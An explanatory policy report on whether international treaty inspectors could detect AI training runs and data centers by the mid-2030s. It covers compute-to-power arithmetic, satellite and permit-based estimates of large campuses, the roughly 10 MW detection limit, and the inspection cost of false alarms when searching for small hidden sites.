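# Large and small AI training runs: which will treaty inspectors be able to find by the mid-2030s?

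## What a training run needs and what a treaty would have to detect

A large AI model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, gets its abilities in a training run. Over weeks or months, thousands of specialized chips adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its output. These chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a handful of manufacturers. Several research groups have therefore proposed international agreements that would restrain dangerous AI development by controlling the hardware, much as nuclear agreements control fissile material. Each state would need a way to check whether the others were complying.

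Developers are building ever larger sites for AI. The largest by power, an Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size of such sites from satellite images and permits. But better methods and chips keep shrinking the site needed to train a model of any given ability. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Some of those models had advanced the frontier, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

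### From operations to megawatts

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A full count includes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a vast body of text, and the reinforcement learning that follows. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. When European lawmakers drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of the total, according to Epoch AI, and leaving out the rest made little difference. The later stages can now use a significant amount of compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that Anthropic's figure covers both pretraining and the later stages.

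Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their performance. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets one H100-equivalent at 1.979×10¹⁵ operations per second, the H100's peak rate with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier runs use. With more precise 16-bit numbers, the peak rate is about half that, close to 10¹⁵, which is convenient for hand calculation.

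No chip works at its peak for months on end. Data arrive late from memory or from other chips, and machines break down. Utilization is the share of peak performance that goes into useful training work, and 40% is a fair assumption for a large run. The number of chips then follows from one division:

chips = FLOP ÷ (operations per second × utilization × seconds)

One H100, at 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40% utilization, delivers about 3.5×10²¹ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The table gives the number of H100s needed to complete runs of four sizes in that time, and the power they draw at about 1 kilowatt (kW) per chip.

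| Training compute | H100s for a 100-day run | Power | H100s for a nine-month run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.3 MW | 110 | 0.1 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 3 MW | 1,100 | 1 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW | 11,000 | 11 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 290 MW | 110,000 | 110 MW |

The kilowatt per chip is the least certain number here. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but a data center also powers the rest of each server, the network and the cooling. To get a site's peak load, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.53 for the server, 1.14 for other computing equipment and 1.4 for cooling and losses, or 2.44 in total. Those ratios describe a newer Nvidia system; if they hold for the H100 too, a site draws about 1.7 kW per chip at peak. Newer chips do more work per watt. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, has 946 MW of computing equipment for 1.11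 million H100-equivalents, or 0.85 kW each. The figure for New Carlisle is 1.27 kW, and cooling and other overheads add 20–50% at both sites. So 1 kW is a little low for a new site and clearly low for one full of old H100s. The assumption about speed errs in the other direction, since a run with 8-bit numbers needs only half as many chips. Overall, the megawatts in the table should be right to within a factor of about two.

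A training run that lasts twice as long needs half as many chips. It uses the same energy, about 70 gigawatt-hours for 10²⁶ FLOP, but draws less power, so it needs less cooling and a smaller grid connection, both of which might reveal a site. Commercial developers have a reason to limit the length of a run, because methods and chips improve in the meantime and a run that starts later can overtake it. Epoch AI estimates that the longest sensible run is about nine months, with a range of six to fourteen, and finds that the length of frontier runs has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020. That limit is economic, so a government that had few chips and wanted to hide a run might accept two years, in which case 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 4,000 H100s.

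The chips also do not all have to be in one place. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that distributed training, in which separate data centers work on one model over long-distance links, could let several groups of around 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. Six such groups, at about 5 MW each, would be enough for the 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP. How much efficiency would be lost is a separate technical question. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the loss is very small.

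The formula counts only the final run and leaves out the experiments and failed attempts that come before it. A project that had to develop its own methods would therefore need more computing than the table shows, which would make it easier for inspectors to find.

### Frontier runs, threshold-level runs and legal limits

A frontier run is a training run at or near the largest scale of its time. The largest that Epoch AI knew of in September 2026 trained Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and used roughly 5×10²⁶ FLOP. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. By the formula, Grok 4's run is equivalent to about 145,000 H100s running for 100 days. The biggest sites now have much more capacity than that. Colossus 2, working with 8-bit numbers at 40% utilization, could perform about 7.6×10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, fifteen times the compute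 used for Grok 4, though its operator also needs chips for experiments and for serving users.

A treaty meant to prevent a particular danger has to detect training runs smaller than those at the frontier. Suppose the parties agree that some fixed level of ability is dangerous, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. That level is the capability threshold, and it does not change over time. A threshold-level run is one just large enough to reach it with the methods of its time, and the required compute is the number of FLOP that run takes. As methods improve, required compute falls while frontier runs keep growing.

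Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on LessWrong, guessed at figures that show the compute needed to match an existing model falling while the largest runs grow. If Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took 3×10²⁶ FLOP, and methods introduced since its pretraining cut the compute needed by a factor of three, a developer could now match it with 10²⁶ FLOP. In the table's terms, that is a drop from about 87,000 H100s to 29,000. For Anthropic's next and larger model, Nesov guessed 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP, or about 430,000 H100s. These are an outsider's inferences from prices and published training curves, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

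The capability threshold is also distinct from the compute limit, the legal figure above which an agreement bans or monitors activity. Negotiators can write a number of FLOP into a treaty and inspectors can check it, but they can't determine a model's abilities by measuring power use. Scher and Thiergart use a limit on training compute for this reason, and call it a proxy for risk. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even perfect verification of a limit would not show that it was the right limit.

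A fixed compute limit will eventually permit the training it was meant to stop if the compute required for that training keeps falling. McCandlish said that a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP on its own could miss some capable models, and according to IT之家, Anthropic has since June 2026 recommended 10²⁵ FLOP for regulating large developers. Lowering the limit restores its coverage, but each tenfold cut also means that a violator needs only a tenth as many chips to exceed it. Proposed treaties would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, which correspond to 290 and 290,000 H100s on the table's assumptions.

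### What it means to verify an agreement

Harack and colleagues define verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. In cooperative verification, a state tries to prove that it is keeping the rules by admitting inspectors and letting them count chips or fit monitoring devices. States can also monitor each other without cooperation, using their own satellites, sensors and intelligence services, which arms-control treaties call national technical means. Harack and colleagues think these can reveal the broad shape of another state's activity, such as its investment in computing and power supply, but reveal little about what the computers are doing.

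Inspectors' work depends on whether a site is declared. When a party to the treaty has declared a facility, inspectors know its address and must establish that the chips there are doing what the operator claims. They have to find an undeclared facility before they can inspect it. Baker and colleagues note that violators might hide a data center, hide a scattered collection of chips, or run an unreported job on chips that inspectors already know about. They describe six layers of verification, including national intelligence, and treat satellite images as a supplement. Their scheme covers the use of thousands of chips for several months. A 100-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which uses 2,900 H100s, barely qualifies, and a 100-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP is too small.

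Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask which part of this effort would fail first if the compute needed for a violation kept falling. They distinguish between controlling chips already under monitoring, controlling newly made chips, and searching for hidden ones. Monitoring works chip by chip, so a smaller violation does not in itself defeat it, and new chips come from so few factories that inspectors could follow them from the production line. The search for hidden sites is more vulnerable, because a small facility looks like an ordinary commercial building and millions of buildings could house one. They put the detection limit, the size below which outside observation no longer reliably finds a data center, at about 10 MW or 10,000 H100-equivalents. They note that this number rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

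On the table's assumptions, a 10 MW site performs about 3.5×10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days and 9×10²⁵ in nine months. That is uncomfortably close to what Anthropic has disclosed about its 2026 models.

### The argument that small runs will defeat verification

The case for expecting treaty verification to fail by the mid-2030s has five premises.

1. Frontier sites are visible from outside and will remain so.
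2. Required compute falls every year.
3. Before the mid-2030s it will fall so far that a threshold-level run fits in a facility below the detection limit.
4. The capability in question will still be dangerous by then.
5. No other means will find or prevent such runs.

If all five premises hold, inspectors will keep finding the giant campuses while the runs the treaty exists to stop take place in buildings nobody has reason to look at. This conclusion depends on every premise except the first, which only supplies the contrast.

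Koopmanschap and Barten support much of the second and third premises, though they set no date. They name two pressures that affect the arithmetic above. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data, reduces the FLOP in the numerator. Better chips reduce the number of chips and the watts needed for the same FLOP, and training over slow links lets a developer spread the remaining chips across several buildings.

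The Anthropic disclosure led backslashN to suspect that the third premise was nearly true already. backslashN was worried about Plan A, a proposed agreement under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If 10²⁶ FLOP or less is enough to train a frontier model, many more clusters are large enough. Nesov correctly answered that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. The disclosure establishes how much compute some strong models of 2026 needed, but whether those models are above or below the capability threshold is a separate judgment.

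The fifth premise has the least support in the verification literature. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips through the supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". Harack and colleagues assume rapid algorithmic progress and small, dispersed data centers, and still judge that states could verify rules on data-center computing after about five years of serious effort. Both approaches would require governments to grant more access than any has yet agreed to.

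Some people argue against a fixed threshold. On this view, an AI system is dangerous when it is well ahead of everyone else's, because otherwise competitors could defend themselves with systems as good or better. Keeping such a lead takes more computing power than competitors can obtain, and therefore large sites, which inspectors can find.

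## How a gigawatt campus is found and measured

Both sides of that dispute assume that outsiders can find the largest sites. The best public evidence comes from Epoch AI, whose database at the end of November 2026 covered 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of computing equipment. Its analysts have no secret sources, so a government's intelligence services could do at least as well.

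### From a news report to a building

Epoch AI usually finds candidate sites through company announcements, press reports, other databases and social media, then looks at images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts scanned images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, where the buildings matched the design of an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they also came across an Amazon site and a Microsoft one.

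From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse except for three kinds of equipment. Rectangular cooling units with fans on top stand on the roof or around the walls, backup diesel generators sit in a row beside the building, and a substation connects the site to the grid. The European Sentinel-2 satellites supply free images about every three days, weather permitting. Each pixel covers ten meters, which is enough to show when land was cleared and buildings went up. Counting fans requires pixels of 30 centimeters or less, and images that sharp cost money and come irregularly.

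Permits provide much of the information that images of a roof can't. Diesel generators pollute, so American developers normally need an air-quality permit, and the application often includes the number and size of the generators, blueprints, and the number of buildings planned. Total backup capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's peak power, but it has become less reliable because the largest sites increasingly have less backup than they need to run at full load.

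### From fans to chips

Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, and the heat has to leave the building. Cooling equipment is therefore a clue to power, and power is a clue to computing capacity and cost, as one of the institute's researchers, Jean-Stanislas Denain, explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. It predicts how much heat a unit can remove from the unit's type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas follow:

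equipment power = heat capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

site power = equipment power × peak overhead

Equipment power is what the computing hardware can draw, and site power adds cooling and losses. The cooling overhead allows for the heat from power supplies and lighting. By default, the peak overhead is 1.2 for operators such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and used the model to estimate 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

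The analysts estimate the number of chips by dividing equipment power by the power that one chip needs, including its share of the server and network. If they don't know the type of chip, they infer it from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier. Sometimes a company discloses the number of chips, and the analysts can then calculate power from that number, which is more reliable.

Epoch AI expects its estimate of equipment power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Its cooling model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of other figures, where those were available. That comparison overstates the model's accuracy, because the analysts had tuned it on the same reference data. Based on manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity could be double or half the prediction. Independent sources narrow the range. For one building at Stargate Abilene,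 OpenAI's campus in Texas, six estimates of site power ran from 139 to 190 MW, and the analysts settled on 147 MW.

Misidentifying the equipment can distort the estimate more than any of this. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, applied the cooling-tower model, and estimated 1.5 GW for a building far too small to use that much power.

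An error of a factor of 1.4 hardly matters for a treaty at this scale, because a campus with either 700 or 1,400 MW of equipment could exceed even the loosest proposed compute limit, 10²⁷ FLOP, within 100 days. Cooling that doesn't show from above would be a bigger problem. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each rack. Operators can also discharge hot water into a river, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* mentions, though this can harm wildlife and US law regulates it. A government set on secrecy might accept the harm, but a thermal camera could reveal the hot water.

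### The largest sites in late 2026

In early November 2026, the Amazon campus at New Carlisle had the most equipment power. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2, in Memphis, from 946 to 1,246 MW, which put Colossus 2 first.

| Site | Chip owner | Users | Equipment power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
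| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for equipment power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, growing by a factor of 2.3 a year. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. Better chips would roughly explain the difference, since their energy efficiency improves by about 40% a year according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. In August 2024 the largest site, a Google data center at Papillion, Nebraska, had about 80,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count. Colossus 2 now has eighteen times as many.

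Construction already under way points to slower growth. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. New Carlisle should reach 1,925 MW that year, and OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico 1,750 MW. Going from 1,246 MW to Fairwater's 2,263 MW would mean a doubling time of about 20 months. The list leaves out projects that have not broken ground, so a fast builder could still exceed these figures. But the ten-month doubling can't last until the mid-2030s, because it would produce a single site of about 1,000 GW by the end of 2034, roughly twice the average output of all US power plants today.

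Forecasts beyond 2028 mostly give totals rather than figures for individual campuses. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports an International Energy Agency projection of 93 large "AI factories" totaling around 50 GW. That averages about 540 MW each, less than half of Colossus 2. The agency sees power grids, not chips, as the bottleneck.

Epoch AI estimates the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of equipment power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. The cost is about $30 billion per gigawatt of site power. At this rate, Fairwater Wisconsin would cost about $86 billion.

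Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW of site power, based partly on projected dates. It also forecast that five campuses would pass 1 GW by July 2026. At the end of November, only New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had clearly done so. Abilene was between 990 and 1,150 MW, assuming standard overheads, and Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta were probably still short. The forecast was more accurate on size, giving Colossus 2 a capacity of 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, very close to the latest estimate. Anyone using such data for early warning should trust a campus's projected size more than its projected opening date.

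### Measuring a campus in Inner Mongolia

Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where many permits are online and companies like to announce their plans. Chinese capacity is harder to measure because the largest tenant, ByteDance, is a private company and most primary sources are in Chinese. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of fifteen. Its own building-by-building count comes to more than 24 GW.

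Measuring one Chinese campus is easier than measuring all of them. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. They left out the north zone because its buildings had few or no cooling towers and so probably don't hold powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, they found four finished buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 MW of equipment.

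They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had colored "ghosts" beside them, which appear when a fan moves while the satellite is recording the picture. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the start of land clearing to October 2023 and the first operating building to June 2025, twenty months later. By August 2026, three of the four buildings were operating.

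The rest of the estimate depends on documents. A reported occupancy rate of about 76% for server racks in the area lowers the power estimate for the three operating buildings to 170 MW. A local government notice helped date the fourth. Cottier and Bye inferred the chips from Huawei's sales, assuming a four-month lag between sale and use, and arrived at about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these have the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity. The images narrow down the power fairly well, but the estimate of computing capacity could be off by a factor of two.

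Huawei's chips also make its sites easier to spot. Horinger draws about 2.1 kW of equipment power per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.84 kW at Colossus 2, so the same training run would need about two and a half times the power and cooling on Huawei's chips.

But Horinger was built openly. Land clearing began after an official ceremony, and Huawei's documentation describes the servers. The case is therefore weak evidence that outsiders could find a campus whose builders were trying to hide it, though it is good evidence that they can measure one in a country with few public permits.

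### What images add to announcements

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which has also published work on reading satellite images of nuclear sites, examined how useful satellite images were in two cases. The first, described in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, is a planned 100 MW data center at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only around August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the company's original opening date of the third quarter of 2025 was also unrealistic.

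The second case is Colossus 1, the older SpaceXAI site in Memphis. The company had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines there, but aerial photographs showed 35 in the spring of 2025. After public complaints, it began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Inspectors could use the same method to check treaty limits on turbines, cooling units or buildings.

FAS is more doubtful about discovery. It concludes that images are better for tracking construction than for following a site's operation or finding sites from scratch, because even a very large data center may look too generic to pick out unless an analyst already knows where to look. The study's author had worked on Epoch AI's database and was not a skeptic of the method. Epoch AI's own practice is consistent with this conclusion, since even the Mississippi search began with the name of a county.

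### How much extra size helps

The Abilene campus covers about 3.5 square kilometers, or 35,000 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image. A site a tenth of the size would still fill 3,500 pixels, and an analyst who knew the county would notice either one. If inspectors already had a 95% chance of finding a 1 GW campus, making it ten times larger could add at most five percentage points. The chance of detection rises steeply near the detection limit, which Koopmanschap and Barten put at about 10 MW, and has largely leveled off by about 1 GW.

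Larger projects produce more leads for a search of satellite images. About 3,000 people were working at Abilene in July 2025, and a project on this scale employs many separate organizations. Epoch AI argues that vetting all those organizations would be hard. It also argues that the common comparison with the Manhattan Project is misleading, because a gigawatt campus is much harder to keep secret. A large site also needs a big grid connection, its own power plant or both. *How AI is powered* (2026), by the campaign group Better Data Center Project, counts 177 GW of planned gas plants dedicated to data centers. Each plant is a second industrial site with its own fuel supply and exhaust stacks.

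Leads appear in China too. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of roughly 1 GW at Ulanqab that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has not confirmed. Press reports based only on unnamed sources have appeared since the summer of 2026, more than a year before the site may begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028.

Inspectors have less warning than the construction schedule of a whole campus suggests, because operators switch on the first buildings long before they finish the last. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, an eighth of its present capacity. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each and 40% utilization, those chips could perform 4.5×10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, nearly as much as Grok 4's training used. Inspectors therefore need to find a campus before its first large building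 starts running, and such buildings can go up quickly. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese firms routinely deliver 100 MW facilities in under twelve months, and SpaceXAI reportedly built Colossus 1 in 122 days.

The first premise holds up well, then, for campuses built as companies build them now, though continued growth will not make it much stronger.

### What stays out of sight

A picture of a working campus doesn't show what the chips are doing. Images taken during construction can reveal the floor layout, and FAS thinks analysts might use it to estimate the number of server racks. Once the roof is on, analysts have only indirect signs, such as moving fans, which mean that something inside is producing heat. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on AI hardware and policy, argued in late 2024 that the type of chip, the number of chips and the power consumption are all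 hard to determine from images. Epoch AI's results have since weakened their point about power, but their point about chips still looks right, since much of the Horinger estimate came from sales data.

Knowing who owns a campus is a poor guide to who uses it, since developers rent much of their computing and often keep the terms secret. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a Chinese campus with 221 MW of equipment and says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips. An operator can also divide a campus among many customers and jobs, which raises the separate problem of a forbidden run inside a declared site.

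DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to people familiar with the project cited by TechNode (2026). The chips are meant to answer users' requests, and the company has no current plans to train models on them. If DeepSeek began training models there after the site opened, the buildings, substation and fans would look the same from above.

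## The smallest data center that outside observers can find

Few other installations need as much cooling and electricity as a gigawatt campus. A one-megawatt data center needs about as much as a large hospital, and most cities have plenty of buildings like that. A good sensor can still register the small site's heat and power draw, but outside observation has a detection limit because nothing distinguishes the site from its neighbors.

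The chance of detection falls gradually as sites shrink, so any single figure for the limit is a simplification. The chance also depends on who is looking, which country they are searching and how many false leads they can follow up. Megawatts are the right unit for a site's size because outsiders see the effects of heat and power, and newer chips do more computing with the same power. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with 10,000 H100-equivalents, a ratio that suits a site full of H100s. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* describes a site close to the limit, with 16 MW of equipment and 20,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, a 10 MW site would hold 12,500 H100-equivalents.

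### How each signal fades

Cooling equipment is the best clue at a large site, but the type of equipment depends on the site's size. Cooling towers, which shed heat by evaporating water, are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. Smaller sites typically use air-cooled chillers, refrigeration machines that blow the heat away with fans. The smallest use units much like ordinary air conditioners. In an appendix, Koopmanschap and Barten compare this equipment with the cooling equipment already in US commercial buildings.

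| Size of site | Typical cooling | Similar equipment on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Tall arrays of cooling towers on the ground, or large water-cooled chiller plants | Cooling towers of any size: 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m², 43% of larger ones |
| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or a concrete pad | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, 19% of floor space |
| 0.1 MW | Small cooling units with outdoor condensers | Packaged air conditioning: 43% of buildings, 58% of floor space |

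Koopmanschap and Barten call a cooling-tower array on a small building anomalous and a chiller unremarkable, although the table gives 3% for both. Their conclusion can still be right, because the towers on ordinary buildings are often small rooftop packages. A 10 MW data center can fit in about 2,000 m², roughly the floor area of a supermarket, and other buildings that size rarely need an industrial cooling plant beside them. A 1 MW data center doesn't stand out in this way, because hospitals, hotels and mid-size offices use the same chillers.

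Some sites lack this clue, including Amazon's standard buildings, which can probably draw more than 10 MW. FAS adds that water-cooled chillers are usually indoors.

Floor area becomes less useful for finding data centers as they get smaller. The Abilene campus fills 35,000 pixels of a free Sentinel-2 image, while a 2,000 m² building fills about 20. An analyst can buy sharper images, but has to know where to point the satellite. A 0.1 MW facility fits in a 12-meter container, which covers less than a third of one Sentinel-2 pixel. Small data centers can also occupy part of an existing office or industrial building, where analysts can't identify them by their footprint.

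Infrared images show heat directly, and researchers disagree about how much they would add. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues call them particularly promising for finding concealed data centers. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings with steady temperatures. Chips run day and night, so a data center may stay within a narrow range while other buildings warm and cool. They think states could use thermal imaging for this within a year.

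The published examples involve sites whose locations were already known. Reporting from the Pulitzer Center describes a satellite heat signal that appeared at a data center owned by Uruguay's state telecom company, Antel, once the servers were running. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* shows warm chillers, transformers and electrical yards at a very large site, where an analyst could tell the active parts from the idle ones. Neither case shows that anyone could find an unknown 1 MW data center by its heat, since it releases about as much as other buildings that use similar power, whatever its machines are doing.

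Limited coverage is another obstacle. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises thermal images with 3.5-meter pixels, so a 2,000 m² building would fill about 160 pixels. But each image covers only 16 square kilometers. Photographing a million square kilometers (a little less than the area of Inner Mongolia) just once would take more than 60,000 images, so for now thermal imaging is better suited to checking a suspect building than to searching a province.

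A data center's electricity use is high and nearly constant, while most commercial buildings use much more power by day than by night. A utility can easily notice such a load at 10 MW, but other facilities have similar ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories also draw steady power at this scale, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. At 1 MW, the steady loads include cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration. At 0.1 MW, the United States alone has millions of comparable customers.

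A foreign government would also need the utility's records to see any of this, and a state breaking a treaty is unlikely to hand them over. Without them, the foreign government can look only for the substation and power lines, which also serve many other kinds of customer.

Smaller data centers need fewer workers and deliveries, so they leave fewer traces. If the number of construction workers fell in proportion to power from Abilene's 3,000, a 10 MW site would have a few dozen, about as many as an ordinary commercial building project. At eight chips per server, 10,000 H100s arrive in 1,250 servers, which a busy warehouse could receive without attracting attention. Fewer employees also means fewer job advertisements, and fewer contractors and neighbors who could tell a reporter about the site.

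Noise, vibration and radio emissions can also help, but the sensors have to be near the building, so Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as a way to confirm a suspicion. Network traffic is even weaker evidence, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the data center.

### The evidence for 10 megawatts

The 10 MW figure is based mainly on Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program for recognizing data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

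Four misses show that small sites are hard to find, but not at what size the program starts to fail. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's detection rate could have dropped sharply anywhere in that range. Even below 3.2 MW the evidence is thin, because a program that finds half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen.

The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many large sites Clymer tested. With ten sites, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence; with a hundred, it could be as high as 3%. They also don't report the program's false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary buildings that it wrongly labels as data centers. Without that rate, nobody can tell how useful the program would be in a search, since it could catch every large site and still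 flag thousands of ordinary buildings.

FAS uses a much higher figure. Its study of satellite images concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may lack the distinctive features, and FAS doubts that analysts could always find even the larger sites without a lead. The two positions are compatible if recognizing a data center in an image is easier than deciding which images to look at.

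Many of the data centers missing from public databases may be visible to anyone who spends the time looking, so the gaps don't show how small a data center outside observers can find. Epoch AI says there are many data centers under 100 MW that could add up to a significant amount of AI computing, and that some sites are too obscure for it to find. Koopmanschap and Barten put the share of the world's frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's catalog at 15%. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The first figure is a share of chips and the second a share of capacity, so they aren't strictly comparable, but much of the difference probably reflects months of extra searching.

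A reasonable working estimate is that a government with sharp images and plenty of analysts could find a data center as small as 10 MW if nobody is trying to hide it. For a small public research group searching an unfamiliar country, 50 to 100 MW seems a more realistic minimum.

### What each find costs in inspections

Someone has to visit the suspicious buildings that a search finds. The more innocent buildings the searchers have to sort through, the more false alarms they get, and the more visits are wasted. Medical screening has the same base-rate problem, since even an accurate test gives mostly false positives when a disease is rare.

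Tests on aerial images suggest how often software gets this wrong. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery* (2026) tested general-purpose detectors, which look for whatever object the user names. One of them, OWLv2, raised 2.2 false alarms for every correct detection. Another, Grounding DINO, raised few false alarms but missed too many objects to be useful.

*From YOLO to VLMs* (2025) covers a task closer to this one, finding wastewater treatment plants in the Middle East and North Africa. Without labeled examples, several AI models found 89–97% of the plants, but about half of their detections were false. With a few labeled examples, Google's Gemma 3 reduced its share of false detections from half to one in seven.

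Those proportions would be far worse in a real search. Gemma 3's results imply that the test included more than a thousand real plants, while a country breaking a treaty might have ten hidden data centers among a million buildings. The useful calculation starts from the buildings themselves:

inspections per find = (hidden sites flagged + ordinary buildings flagged) ÷ hidden sites flagged

Suppose a country has a million commercial buildings and ten hidden data centers, either all 1 MW or all 10 MW. If the country resembles the United States, 3% of its buildings, or 30,000, have central chillers like those of a 1 MW site. Far fewer, at a guess 1,000, have a cooling plant fit for a 10 MW site. Suppose also that software and analysts together wrongly flag 5% of these look-alikes, and that they find all ten sites at 10 MW, in line with Clymer's result, and half of them at 1 MW, which is optimistic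 given the four misses.

| | Ten hidden sites of 10 MW | Ten hidden sites of 1 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary buildings with similar cooling | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| False alarms at 5% | 50 | 1,500 |
| Hidden sites flagged | 10 | 5 |
| Total inspections | 60 | 1,505 |
| Inspections per find | 6 | 301 |

Finding a site a tenth of the size therefore takes fifty times as many inspections. If the country had only one hidden site, finding it would take 51 inspections at 10 MW and about 3,000 at 1 MW. At 0.1 MW, nothing visible distinguishes a data center from its neighbors, so flagging buildings is no better than choosing them at random. With 430,000 air-conditioned buildings and ten hidden sites, inspectors would need about 43,000 visits for each site they found.

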